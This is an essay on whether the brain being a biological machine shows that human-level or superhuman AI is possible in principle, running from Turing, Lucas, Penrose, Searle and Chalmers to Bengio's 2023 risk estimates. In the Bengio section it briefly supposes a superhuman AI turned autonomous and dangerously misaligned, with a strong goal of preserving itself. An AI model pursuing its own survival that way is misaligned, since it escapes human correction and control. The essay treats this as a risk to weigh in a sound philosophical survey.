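# The brain-as-machine argument that superhuman AI is possible in principle

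## Turing's 1951 argument and the ideas it rests on

The premise of the brain-as-machine argument about artificial intelligence (AI) is that a biological machine, the brain, produces human intelligence. The conclusion is that no known principle stops people from building machines that match or surpass that intelligence. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of modern machine learning, made this argument in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (June 2023). He wrote that there is a scientific consensus that brains are biological machines, and "no evidence of inherent impossibility" of building machines at least as intelligent as people.

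Here, a machine is any complex system whose parts and their interactions are governed by laws. It need not have been designed, so a liver or a single cell counts. Something is possible in principle if neither logic nor the laws of nature rule it out, regardless of how much it would cost, how difficult it would be or when it might happen.

The core of the argument is much older than Bengio's sentence. The British mathematician Alan Turing gave it on BBC radio on 15 May 1951, in a talk called *Can Digital Computers Think?* Mathematicians of the time planned every step of a computer's work in advance, and most scientists, Turing told his listeners, regarded the phrase "mechanical brain" as a newspaper stunt. He thought the description "not altogether unreasonable", and he had an argument for it:

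1. A digital computer can imitate any machine of a very wide class, namely the machines that take in data and later print out results.
2. To bring this about, one programs the computer to calculate what the other machine would do in given circumstances, and to print the same answers.
3. Real brains, in animals and in people, are a sort of machine, and they belong to that class.
4. So a digital computer with a suitable program will behave like a brain.

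Turing did not defend step 3. He said only that the conclusion follows if one accepts it.

### Universality

Steps 1 and 2 rest on a property that Turing called universality. A universal computer can, with enough memory and time, carry out any computation that any other computer can. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) illustrates the idea with a wheel that has three positions. Once a second the wheel clicks from position 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, or from 3 back to 1, unless someone holds down a lever that keeps it in place. A lamp lights when the wheel is in position 3. These rules fit into a small table, and anyone who has the table, the starting position and a record of when the lever was held can work out when the lamp will be on.

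A computer can do the same working-out. It stores the table, records the current position, looks up the next one and prints "on" or "off". A more complicated machine needs a longer table, but the lookup procedure is the same. Turing could therefore say that imitating more complicated machines takes larger computers and longer programs, but never a more complicated kind of computer. He compared it to two men writing their autobiographies. The one with the eventful life needs more paper and more thought about what to write, but not a different sort of pen.

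In 1936 Turing defined an idealised device, now known as a Turing machine, that models a person calculating by fixed rules with pencil and paper. He proved that one such device, the universal machine, can compute whatever any of the others can. As the philosopher Jack Copeland explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, Turing did not prove that this machine can simulate every physical system, brains included, though many later writers have taken universality to prove more than it does. No Turing machine can compute certain mathematical functions, and Copeland regards it as an open question whether a finished neuroscience will need any of them. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed the wider claim that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate every finitely realizable physical system. This claim is a conjecture about physics, known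 as the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle.

Turing himself did not make the mistake. In the broadcast he listed the points at which a critic could reasonably challenge him.

### The conditions Turing attached

Turing said that a computer can imitate a machine only if that machine is more like a calculator than a bulldozer. He thought this was a mild restriction because he was discussing brains, not feet or jaws.

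The argument also requires that the brain's behaviour be predictable by calculation. Turing noted in the talk that the astrophysicist Arthur Eddington had argued that quantum indeterminacy makes such a prediction impossible even in theory, but he gave no direct answer. He had answered a similar objection in 1950. He conceded then that the nervous system varies continuously rather than in discrete steps, and that a small error about the size of one nerve impulse may make a large difference to the next. His reply used the differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities and so gives slightly inexact results. A digital computer could not predict exactly what the analyser would print if someone asked it for the value of π. But the computer could pick at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities, and a questioner would find it very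 hard to tell the two machines apart.

The same move greatly weakens Eddington's point. If chance events in the brain matter to thought, the computer needs a source of chance with the right odds. Turing mentioned a roulette wheel and a supply of radium as such sources in the broadcast, though he did so to explain how a machine might seem to have free will. The move doesn't guarantee that the odds are computable, so Copeland's question remains open.

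The last conditions were storage and speed. Speed worried Turing little, because in 1950 he had reckoned that the parts of a computer most like nerve cells ran about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do. For storage, he guessed that imitating a human brain would take a machine at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester computer, one of the first electronic computers. By his 1950 account the Manchester computer held about 165,000 binary digits, and a hundred times that is about two megabytes. The same paper gives estimates for the brain of between 10^10 and 10^15 binary digits, and allows up to 10^9 (125 megabytes) for a machine that could pass as human in typed conversation. These figures are loose, but the differences between them matter little, since an ordinary phone today stores about a thousand times the 10^9 figure and Turing already saw storage as a technical and financial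 matter.

He took the lack of a program far more seriously. He said that programming a computer to behave like a brain was something like trying to write a treatise about family life on Mars while stuck on a desert island, without enough paper or any idea what to put on it. He called this the wisest ground for criticising talk of electronic brains, and agreed with the critics who raised it. In 1950 he had estimated that sixty people writing the program by hand, at his own rate of a thousand digits a day, might finish in fifty years if they never threw anything away. He hoped to shorten the work by programming something like a child's mind and then teaching it. This was a good guess, since today's AI systems get most of their abilities from training.

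Near the end of the talk, Turing discussed why people dislike the idea of a thinking machine. One reason was that "it might think more intelligently than we do, and then where should we be?" If this happened at all, he expected it within the next thousand years. The four steps of his argument don't lead to this possibility, because a computer that imitates a brain perfectly is as clever as that brain. Turing did say that a larger computer could imitate an even more complicated brain, but this presupposes that such a brain is possible.

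### Functionalism and multiple realizability

The argument itself also has a gap. Step 4 is about behaviour, so it leaves open whether a computer that gives every answer a certain brain would give is thinking or only producing the outward signs of thinking. According to the editorial introduction to *Can Digital Computers Think? (1951)*, Turing held that a machine that imitates the brain's intellectual behaviour deserves to be called a brain. The brain's other properties did not interest him. On another occasion he remarked that the brain has the consistency of cold porridge, and that nobody should hold a machine's hardness against it.

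In the 1960s the American philosopher Hilary Putnam supplied a theory of mind, functionalism, that would justify this attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines it as the view that a state is a pain or a belief because of the role it plays in the system it belongs to, not because of its internal constitution. On a deliberately crude version, pain is whatever state tends to be caused by bodily injury and tends to cause the belief that something is wrong, the desire for it to stop, and wincing.

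*The nature of mental states* (Putnam, 1975; first published in 1967) describes the roles with tables like the one for Turing's wheel. For each internal state and set of sensory inputs, the table gives the probability of each possible next state and movement, without specifying the organism's chemistry. On this view, an organism is in pain when it has the right kind of table and receives the right inputs.

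Putnam argued mainly against the rival view that pain is a particular physical and chemical state of the brain. If that were so, the same state would have to occur in mammals, reptiles and octopuses whenever they are in pain, and never in a creature that feels no pain. The rival view must also hold for every other mental state, so it would be false if mammals and octopuses shared even one, such as hunger, that had a different physical basis in each. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that they share such a state. He admitted that separate evolution might have produced the same brain states in both by coincidence, as it produced eyes of nearly identical structure. He argued from plausibility and presented functionalism as an empirical hypothesis.

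Multiple realizability is the possibility that different materials can carry out the same function. It does not by itself involve computers. Computational functionalism is the view that the functions that matter for the mind are computations, so any hardware running them would do. In *Functionalism, computationalism, and mental states*, Piccinini (2004) traced how philosophers came to conflate functionalism with the claim that the mind computes. He assumed from the start that neither entails the other. An engine's valve lifter, for example, is defined by its function, and various parts could serve as one, but it works by pushing, not by computing. Putnam was careful about this at first. In a 1962 lecture that Piccinini quotes, he called it "somewhat unlikely" that the mind or the brain is a Turing machine, mainly because its workings probably depend partly on chance.

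Putnam later rejected the whole position. Shagrir (2005), in *The rise and fall of computational functionalism*, calls him the father of the doctrine and holds him largely responsible for its demise. One of his later objections was that, under a loose enough description, any ordinary physical object runs every program, so any such object would meet the condition of "running the right program". The philosopher David Chalmers answered in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* that the objection does not refute computational theories of mind but shows that they need a stricter account of what it takes to run a program.

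An argument about intelligence only has to show that other materials can support abilities such as proving theorems or running a company, not that a machine with those abilities would feel anything. Putnam (1964) wrote in *Robots* that if the brain is simply a certain kind of network, then a robot with a similar network of flip-flops (electronic switches with two states) would have exactly the same psychology as a human. He meant that the same psychological laws would hold of both, and he added that having a psychology in this sense does not imply being conscious.

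### A neuron, a relay and a bulldozer

The network Putnam had in mind came from the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), they treated a neuron as a device that either fires or does not. It fires when a fixed number of its incoming connections are active at nearly the same moment and no inhibitory connection is active.

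Take such a neuron with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is 1 (active) or 0 (silent). In modern notation, give each input a weight of 1 and the neuron a threshold of 2. The rule is then:

output = 1 if x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2, and otherwise 0.

The four possible pairs of inputs, 00, 01, 10 and 11, give sums of 0, 1, 1 and 2. The neuron fires only in the last case, so it computes the logical operation AND. An engineer can get the same result by wiring two relays, which are switches worked by electromagnets, one after the other, so that current reaches a lamp only if both are closed. Two transistors in series also work. The cell, the relays and the transistors differ in size, speed and chemistry, but they all give the same output for each pair of inputs. With a threshold of 1, the neuron computes OR instead. McCulloch and Pitts showed how to build networks with a specified behavior from elements about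 this simple, including one that reproduces a known illusion in which a brief touch of something cold feels warm.

Real neurons are more complicated than the idealised ones in this example, as McCulloch and Pitts knew. They described learning, for instance, as a lasting change in the network. They treated their fixed networks as formally equivalent to changing ones, but said that this equivalence was not a factual explanation of learning. The example therefore establishes multiple realizability only for idealised neurons. Whether everything that real neurons contribute to thought can also be realized in other materials is an empirical question.

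It also helps explain Turing's contrast between the calculator and the bulldozer. A computer that simulates a pocket calculator really does add, and its sums are as good as the original's, because a calculator's product is information and an accurate simulation produces the same information. A bulldozer's product is displaced soil, and a computer that simulates one produces only numbers describing where the soil would have gone. So imitating a thing amounts to doing what it does when the result that matters is an output a computer can give.

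Much of what people call intelligence falls on the calculator's side of this line. A move found by a simulated chess player can win a real game, and a simulated mathematician's proof is a real proof. Digestion falls on the bulldozer's side. Manual skill is in between, because a computer can work out the signals for a hand but someone must supply the hand. It is much harder to say where feeling and understanding belong, and a large part of the later dispute is about that question.

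### Four claims

People who cite the argument may have any of four claims in mind, and each needs its own support.

1. A machine can be as intelligent as a human. If brains are machines in the wide sense above, every living person is an example. The claim becomes interesting when it is about machines that people make, of whatever material.
2. A digital computer can be as intelligent as a human. This takes universality, plus Turing's assumption that calculation can predict what a brain does, at least up to the right odds.
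3. A machine can be more intelligent than a human. Copying a brain yields that brain's abilities and no more, so this claim needs some reason to think that the human brain is not the upper limit.
4. People can in practice build a machine that is as intelligent as a human, or more so. For this they need the program, or a way of finding it, along with the hardware and the money. Possibility in principle guarantees none of these.

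Someone can accept that brains are machines and still deny that a computer could match one, for example because they think neurons use a physical process that no program can reproduce. Another person may accept every claim about what is possible in principle but expect that nobody will ever work out how to build such a computer.

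## Objections from 1961 to 1994 and Chalmers's reply of 2010

Turing did not argue for his premise that brains are machines. Chalmers did, nearly sixty years later, and he also sorted the main objections of the intervening decades by the premise that each critic rejected. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, called his version the emulation argument. A brain emulation is a simulation of a brain's internal processes detailed enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. The argument runs as follows:

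1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If people emulate it, there will be human-level AI.
4. So, unless something prevents it, there will be human-level AI before long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and the possible obstacles are disasters, lack of interest and deliberate efforts to stop the work. The conclusion is therefore a forecast, which is a stronger claim than possibility in principle. Anyone who wants only the weaker claim can drop the dates and argue that if brain emulation is possible, so is human-level AI.

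Chalmers based premise 1 on biology. Every organ of the body appears to be a machine in the wide sense, and he saw no reason to think the brain is an exception. For premise 2, he reasoned that a simulation can follow the smallest physical processes to any desired accuracy, and that simulating a machine's smallest parts accurately enough amounts to emulating the machine. This comes close to assuming the unproven Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. He also pointed out that scientists keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines, with no apparent limit. Premise 3 is nearly true by definition, because an emulation behaves roughly as a human does and Chalmers assumed that anything that behaves this way has human-level intelligence.

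The philosopher J. R. Lucas rejected premise 1. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus denied that any computer could emulate human thought, which challenges premise 2. The philosopher John Searle accepted that brains are machines but denied that a computer emulation of one would have a mind.

### Lucas and Gödel's theorem

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, started from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel had proved in 1931. It concerns formal systems. A formal system is a fixed list of axioms together with fixed rules for deriving further statements, and it is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In slightly modernised form, the argument goes like this:

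1. Take any machine that someone proposes as a model of the mind. It has a limited number of built-in assumptions and types of operation. Write the assumptions down as axioms and the operations as rules, and call the resulting formal system F. The statements of arithmetic that the machine can produce as true are the ones that F proves.
2. If F covers addition and multiplication, Gödel's method yields a sentence G that means, in effect, "F does not prove this sentence".
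3. Suppose F proved G. F is strong enough to check its own proofs, so it would also prove that G has a proof, and this is the negation of G. F would then be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G.
4. That is exactly what G states, so G is true.
5. The machine cannot produce G as true, but a person who follows these steps can see that it is. The machine is therefore not a complete model of the mind.

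Adding G to the machine's axioms does not answer the argument, because the new system has a Gödel sentence of its own. The same is true if the machine gets a rule for adding such sentences forever. Lucas argued that adding a source of chance, like Turing's roulette wheel, does not help either, because a machine that is to avoid falsehoods can use chance only to choose among valid steps. He compared the dispute to a game in which the mechanist first names a definite machine and Lucas then finds the sentence that defeats it.

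Lucas recalled in *Minds, Machines and Gödel: a Retrospect* (2003) that he had written the paper in the wake of Turing's 1950 article, which already contained a reply to arguments of this type. Turing agreed that any given computer will answer some yes-or-no questions wrongly or never answer them. But he observed that people had only asserted, without proof, that the human intellect has no such limits. He added that humans give wrong answers too often to take much pride in a machine's failure. He also argued that a person who finds a question one machine can't answer has beaten only that machine, since another may be able to answer it.

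Lucas had a good answer to the last of these remarks. He was asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which are superior, and a single difference is enough to show that they are not. But his answer does not supply the missing proof that humans are free of the limitation.

The place where Lucas needs that proof is step 4. What the reasoning establishes is not G itself but a conditional: if F is consistent, then G is true. Write Con(F) for the statement that F is consistent. For a consistent system F of ordinary strength, the position is this:

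- F proves "if Con(F), then G".
- F does not prove Con(F). This is Gödel's second theorem.
- F does not prove G.

The machine can therefore reach the conditional, just as the human can. The human can go further only by knowing that F is consistent. If F is supposed to describe the human's own mind, the human must know that their own reasoning will never lead to a contradiction.

Lucas saw the problem and conceded that "there is no absolute proof of this". He argued that an inconsistent formal system proves every statement, whereas people do not assert just anything. When they notice a contradiction, they treat it as a mistake and withdraw one side. He thought a mind could reasonably assert its own consistency on informal grounds, and said that thought would be impossible without that assumption.

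This defence shows that people try to be consistent, but not that they succeed. Lucas himself supplied the counterexample of naive set theory, the common-sense way of reasoning about collections, which seemed sound until it turned out to contain a contradiction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* points out that people might have to assume they are consistent in order to think at all, and still be inconsistent.

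The same article describes a further difficulty, which the philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised in 1967. Writing down a system's Gödel sentence requires a thorough understanding of the system, and a formal system that matched a human mind might be far too complex for any human to understand. Lucas answered that other mathematicians and computers could help. They might well help him find the sentence, but he would still have to know that the system was consistent before he could call the sentence true.

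The philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered a simpler rebuttal in *Minds, Machines and Gödel: A Reply to Mr Lucas* (1962). He thought the argument looked like "a kind of logical conjuring-trick", and asked what Lucas should make of the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas cannot assert it without contradicting himself, while everybody else can see that it is true. Others can therefore do something that Lucas cannot, but this does not show whether he is a machine.

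In a 1951 lecture, Gödel concluded more carefully that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine or there are mathematical problems of a certain type that are absolutely unsolvable. Lucas believed that Gödel privately rejected the second possibility, but his theorem doesn't rule it out.

Even if Lucas were right, his argument would not show that people cannot build an intelligent artefact, whether or not it counts as a machine. He allowed that machines might one day outdo human minds in nearly every respect. He also considered Turing's suggestion that a sufficiently complex machine might behave in a quite new way, and replied that it might "begin to have a mind of its own". He would then have refused to call it a machine, because people could no longer work out what it could do from its parts and how they fit together. But he accepted that people might create such a mind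 by building "very, very complicated systems" of valves and relays.

### Penrose's physics and Dreyfus's skills

Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The 1994 version, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, is a proof by contradiction. Suppose a formal system F captures everything a mathematician can prove. She knows that her reasoning is sound, meaning that whatever she proves is true. So F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the assumption that F captures her reasoning. She therefore knows that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. F′ cannot prove that sentence. But under the starting assumption, F′ also captures her reasoning, so it should be able to prove whatever she can. Penrose concluded that no formal system captures her reasoning.

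Chalmers thought the weakest point of Penrose's argument was the assumption that a mathematician knows she is sound, and argued in 1995 that this assumption leads to a contradiction on its own. The history of mathematics also gives reason to doubt it. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood showed it was wrong eleven years later. Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct such errors, and that his argument only concerns truths they regard as unassailable. The computer scientist Drew McDermott found this notion too vague to support the argument. It also brings back Lucas's problem, because mathematicians would have to know that nothing they regard as unassailable is ever false.

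No argument that human cognition is non-computable has gained general acceptance. Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, contrasted these arguments with Turing's proof, which logicians generally accept, that no program can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop.

Penrose held that the brain is a physical system and that consciousness arises from quantum processes in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. Ordinary quantum randomness would not be enough for his argument, because a computer can calculate the odds, as Turing proposed to do. Penrose needed a physical process that no computer can simulate, and he expected that understanding it would take new physics. If such a process exists, the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle and Chalmers's main ground for premise 2 are both false.

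The evidence for such a process in the brain is thin. The vision scientist Stanley Klein objected that quantum effects would be hard to find in the brain because it is too warm and its proteins are too floppy. He added that Penrose had conceded that neurons fire in a classical, non-quantum way. Chalmers remarked that it is no easier to see why quantum processes in microtubules should produce consciousness than why computations should. McDermott added that the plausibility of Penrose's quantum theory depends entirely on the Gödel argument. This is slightly overstated, since Penrose also appealed to experiments on the timing of conscious decisions, but the Gödel argument was his main reason for looking beyond known physics.

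In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus attacked the idea, then dominant in AI research, that intelligence consists in applying explicit rules to symbols. An experienced driver, for example, brakes without looking up a rule. This objection did not rely on exotic physics. Chalmers reads Dreyfus as denying that the brain is a rule-following symbolic system but allowing that it may be a mechanical system of another kind. It might work by subsymbolic processes, like a network of simple units in which no single unit stands for a word or a rule.

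Dreyfus's view is compatible with the premise that the brain is a machine, and even with the claim that a digital computer can do what the brain does. A computer can simulate a network by calculating what each unit does. It then follows rules about units and connections, not rules about a skill such as braking. Engineers run today's large neural networks this way. So Dreyfus had a strong case against one method of programming computers, but not against computers in general.

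### Searle's Chinese room

Searle argued against what he called strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things and has a mind. His example was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answers questions about stories. Given a story in which a man gets a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying, the program can infer that he did not eat the hamburger.

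Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined himself doing the computer's job. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules for choosing which characters to hand out when certain others come in. He knows no Chinese, and the rules identify the characters only by their shapes. He does not know that the incoming characters are stories and questions, or that the ones he hands out are answers. He becomes so good at following the rules, and the programmers at writing them, that nobody outside can distinguish his answers from a native speaker's. Yet he does not understand a word of the Chinese. Since he does everything the computer does, Searle concluded, a computer does not understand Chinese just because it runs the program.

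The most common reply to Searle's Chinese room argument was that the whole system, including the rule book and the scratch paper, understands Chinese even though the man does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the systems reply can say that his head would then contain two systems, only one of which understands Chinese. Searle found this absurd, mainly because the Chinese system would only shuffle symbols, but whether shuffling symbols can amount to understanding is the point in dispute.

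Another reply, which bears directly on brain emulation, supposes that the program simulates every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker. Searle responded by replacing the man's rule book with a system of water pipes that has one connection for each synapse (a junction between neurons). The man turns the valves as the program directs, and Chinese answers come out. Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. In his view, the simulation copies the pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to produce understanding. He argued that simulating understanding does not produce real understanding, just as simulating a storm does not make anyone wet. In terms of Turing's contrast, Searle grouped understanding with what a bulldozer does.

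He did not conclude that machines cannot think. His answer to that question was "We are precisely such machines." Searle (1984), in *Beer Cans & Meat Machines*, a BBC lecture, went through several questions that people tend to run together. Can a machine think? Yes, because humans are machines and they think. Can an artefact think? Yes, in principle, since a molecule-for-molecule copy of a human would presumably think as well. Can something think just because it runs the right program? No, and he gave a short argument for this answer:

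1. Programs consist entirely of formal rules for handling symbols (syntax).
2. Minds have contents: thoughts are about things (semantics).
3. Syntax is not sufficient for semantics.
4. So no program is sufficient by itself for a mind.

Paul and Patricia Churchland, two philosophers who work closely with neuroscience, replied to Searle in *Scientific American* with *Could a machine think?* (Churchland and Churchland, 1990). They said he had no right to assume that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. That assumption was almost the conclusion he wanted, and researchers in classical, symbol-based AI were trying to disprove it. Searle depended on the Chinese room to make it plausible, so the Churchlands constructed a parallel story about light.

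In 1864 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell proposed that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The Churchlands imagined a critic who says that forces alone can never be sufficient for light. To prove it, he has a man wave a magnet up and down in a dark room. According to Maxwell this makes electromagnetic waves, but the room stays dark. The critic is wrong because the man moves the magnet too slowly, by a factor of about 10^15, and the waves he makes are too long and too weak for human eyes. The Churchlands thought that a man shuffling Chinese symbols by hand might mislead people in the same way.

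They had a similar answer to Searle's Chinese gym, in which people act as the units of a network. They replied that no single neuron understands English, just as no single person in the gym understands Chinese. By their estimate, a fair simulation of a brain would need at least 10^14 people, the population of more than 10,000 Earths. They saw no reason to trust anyone's intuition about whether such a system would think.

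The parody shows that the Chinese room argument is not a proof, but it does not show that symbol manipulation can produce understanding. Physicists accepted Maxwell's theory because light and electromagnetic waves turned out to have the same measurable properties, and the Churchlands had no comparable evidence about understanding. They were pessimistic about classical AI and put their hopes in massively parallel machines built more like brains, which they said would escape Searle's argument because they do not work by applying rules to symbols. This is less convincing when a digital computer simulates the parallel machine, since a man with a rule book could carry out that simulation too.

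### What Chalmers's answers cost

Chalmers believed that all these objections fail, but he also gave two answers that do not depend on refuting them.

Chalmers replied to Lucas, Penrose and Dreyfus that nothing in the argument requires the artificial system to be a computer. If the brain relies on non-computable quantum processes or on subsymbolic ones, engineers could build a device that uses the same processes. He made the same point to the logician Selmer Bringsjord, who holds that human minds exceed what any Turing machine can do, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, a response to 26 commentaries on his article. If humans are natural systems that can do this, Chalmers argued, then natural processes make it possible, and he saw no obvious reason why people could not use them.

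This answer is reasonable, but it changes the argument. It keeps the claim that people could build a machine as intelligent as a human, but gives up the claim that a digital computer could be one. That concession matters little for Dreyfus's objection, because digital computers can simulate subsymbolic networks, but it matters a great deal for Penrose's. If Penrose is right, faster chips and better programs would not lead to human-level AI on their own, because people would first have to discover the new physics and learn to engineer with it. The words "before long" in premise 2 would then have much less support.

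Chalmers's other answer was to Searle and the philosopher Ned Block, who had both argued that a system might behave intelligently without being intelligent. For the purposes of the argument, Chalmers defined intelligence by behaviour alone, meaning the outputs a system produces and those it would produce in other situations. He argued that a machine whose outputs appear superintelligent will transform the world whether or not it understands anything.

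Searle could accept all of this. In the 1984 lecture he said that computers can simulate any process that has a formal description, and he expected them to become much better at simulating human behaviour. He never named an intellectual task that a computer could not perform. Given Chalmers's stipulation, the Chinese room is no objection to human-level AI, but the conclusion then leaves open whether an emulated brain would understand or feel. Chalmers thought it would if it copied the brain's internal computational structure as well as its outputs, but he needed a separate argument for that.

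Chalmers took more seriously the objection that the brain may not be entirely mechanical. On a strong form of dualism, which goes back to Descartes, consciousness is non-physical and substantially affects what the brain does. If people could neither emulate nor artificially create these non-physical processes, human-level AI might be impossible. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism, but he saw little evidence for this one and doubted that any causal role consciousness plays would be impossible to emulate. Still, he wrote that while so little is known about the brain and consciousness, the matter cannot "be regarded as entirely settled". Premise 1 is thus a well-supported empirical claim that a discovery about the brain could still overturn.

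### The evolutionary argument

Chalmers also gave an argument that does not involve copying a brain. Evolution produced human-level intelligence without any intelligence or foresight. People have both, so they should be able to produce such intelligence too, and much faster. They could, for instance, set up an artificial evolution in which programs vary and the more capable ones survive.

This argument addresses the difficulty Turing took most seriously, the lack of a program. Evolution found a working design without understanding how brains work, so perhaps engineers can do so too. Chalmers also thought that people could use a method like artificial evolution to go beyond human-level intelligence, whereas making a brain emulation more accurate does not make it more intelligent.

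A critic can say that evolution had supernatural or other non-mechanical help. To isolate that disagreement, Chalmers suggested rewording the premise to say that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". A harder objection is that evolution may have needed an enormously complex history, hundreds of millions of years long, that nobody could reproduce. Chalmers replied that people would only need to find a process similar enough to produce intelligence, possibly by a quite different route. He admitted that he had no conclusive argument that such a process is within reach.

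Evolution may also have needed extraordinary luck to produce intelligence. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, two researchers on the future of AI, pointed out in their commentary that intelligent beings can only find themselves in a place where intelligence evolved. Even if this happens on only one planet in a billion billion, the inhabitants of that planet will see that evolution succeeded there, and they may wrongly infer that it was easy. Intelligence that evolved separately, as in octopuses, is better evidence of how easily it evolves, because humans would exist whether or not octopuses were intelligent.

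Chalmers accepted that these doubts were serious enough to make the evolutionary argument secondary to the one from emulation. The doubts mainly affect the forecast of how long AI will take. If intelligence took a great deal of luck to evolve, people may need far longer than a few centuries to produce it by artificial evolution, but the laws of nature still allow that outcome.

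## Bengio's 2023 version and the step from human-level to superhuman

In 2010 Chalmers thought human-level AI somewhat more likely than not before 2100. By 2023 Bengio believed that superhuman AI might be only five years away, and he used the brain-as-machine argument to persuade people to take catastrophic risks from AI seriously. He made the argument in two blog posts, in May and June, and claimed more in the May post.

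In the May post, *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Bengio started from two hypotheses:

1. "Human-level intelligence is possible because brains are biological machines."
2. A computer with human-level learning abilities would generally surpass human intelligence, because computers have technological advantages over brains.

Hypothesis 1 is true if read literally, because people exist. But Bengio meant it as a claim about AI, since he added that if people worked out the principles behind their own intelligence, they should be able to build AI systems that match or surpass it. To prove this, he would have to show that the brain is a machine and that whatever makes it intelligent would also work in a computer.

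In June he wrote only that there is no evidence that building such machines is inherently impossible. To defend this, he has to examine the arguments for impossibility, such as those of Lucas and Penrose, and find that none of them holds up. That is easier than showing that a computer could do it, but it establishes less, because an argument no one has thought of yet could still succeed. In 1930 most mathematicians knew of no reason why a consistent formal system could not prove every truth of arithmetic, and in 1931 Gödel proved that no such system can.

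The weaker claim was enough for Bengio's purpose, as his own way of estimating the risk makes clear. In the June post, Bengio asked experts for the probabilities of four statements:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- B: if A is true, someone will deliberately tell such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- C: if A is true, someone's instructions will make such an AI autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for instance with a strong goal of preserving itself.
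- D: if A happens and then B or C does, existing defences will prevent a catastrophe.

He combined them like this:

risk ≈ P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, assuming they are independent. With the made-up values 0.5, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the risk is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2, or 6%.

If superhuman AI were impossible, P(A) would be zero and so would the product. Denying the possibility is therefore the quickest way to dismiss the risk, and the brain-as-machine argument is meant to counter that denial. It provides very little evidence about how large P(A) is. For that, Bengio relied on the unexpected abilities of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which had led him to shorten his estimate for superhuman intelligence from 20–100 years to 5–20 years.

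At one point in his May 2023 post, Bengio did not separate what is possible from what people already understand. He restated Hypothesis 1 as "we understand principles that can give rise to human-level learning abilities", but brains being machines does not imply that people already understand those principles. Later in the post, he said more carefully that people could build a dangerous superintelligence once they knew the required principles.

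### Two ways to reject Hypothesis 1

According to Bengio, anyone who rejects Hypothesis 1 must either believe that intelligence has some supernatural ingredient or reject computational functionalism. He described computational functionalism as "the basic hypothesis behind computer science", which makes rejecting it sound more drastic than it is. Someone can accept all of computer science, including universality, and still doubt that minds are programs.

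Several people have rejected computational functionalism without appealing to the supernatural. Penrose argued from his views about physics, and Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, in a 2022 book, argued from the mathematics of complex systems. Others have argued from biology.

One of them is Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, who argued in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that consciousness depends on being alive. He did not appeal to any vital force, and he allowed that life need not be carbon-based. His main point was that brains have no sharp division between software and hardware like the one engineers build into computers. For example, some nerve impulses protect the neuron from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds, so signalling also helps maintain the cell.

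The philosopher Rosa Cao made a related argument in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022). She accepted functionalism but thought Putnam had been too confident that very different materials could perform the same mental functions. She argued that evolution has tangled the brain's information processing with its metabolism, and that the more functions a part has, the fewer materials can perform them all. One of her examples is nitric oxide, a signalling molecule that passes freely through cell membranes. According to Seth, a silicon replacement for a neuron would have to detect this molecule at an infeasible number of places.

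Ned Block thinks biology may matter in another way. According to the philosopher Michael Pelczar in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Cao thinks biology is needed because nothing else can do the same job, while Block thinks it contributes something beyond that job. Pelczar places Block at the far end of the debate, among those who hold that only a biological organism can have a mind like ours. Block sounded less certain in a January 2026 interview with the physicist Sean Carroll. He called himself a physicalist and said that the brain's mechanisms matter, not the material they are made of. He gave even odds on whether consciousness depends on the brain's computations or on the biological processes that carry them out.

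Bengio defined computational functionalism as a view about intelligence "and even our consciousness", but these critics' doubts are mostly about consciousness. Seth defines intelligence by what a system can do, and consciousness by whether it feels like something to be that system. Block told Carroll that a machine that carries out the computations involved in reasoning is arguably reasoning, but that consciousness may be more like a rainstorm, a comparison Searle also made. Cao's doubts cover the whole collection of mental states an animal has in ordinary life. She is "agnostic, or even optimistic" about very specific abilities under restricted conditions, because artificial networks have already had striking successes there.

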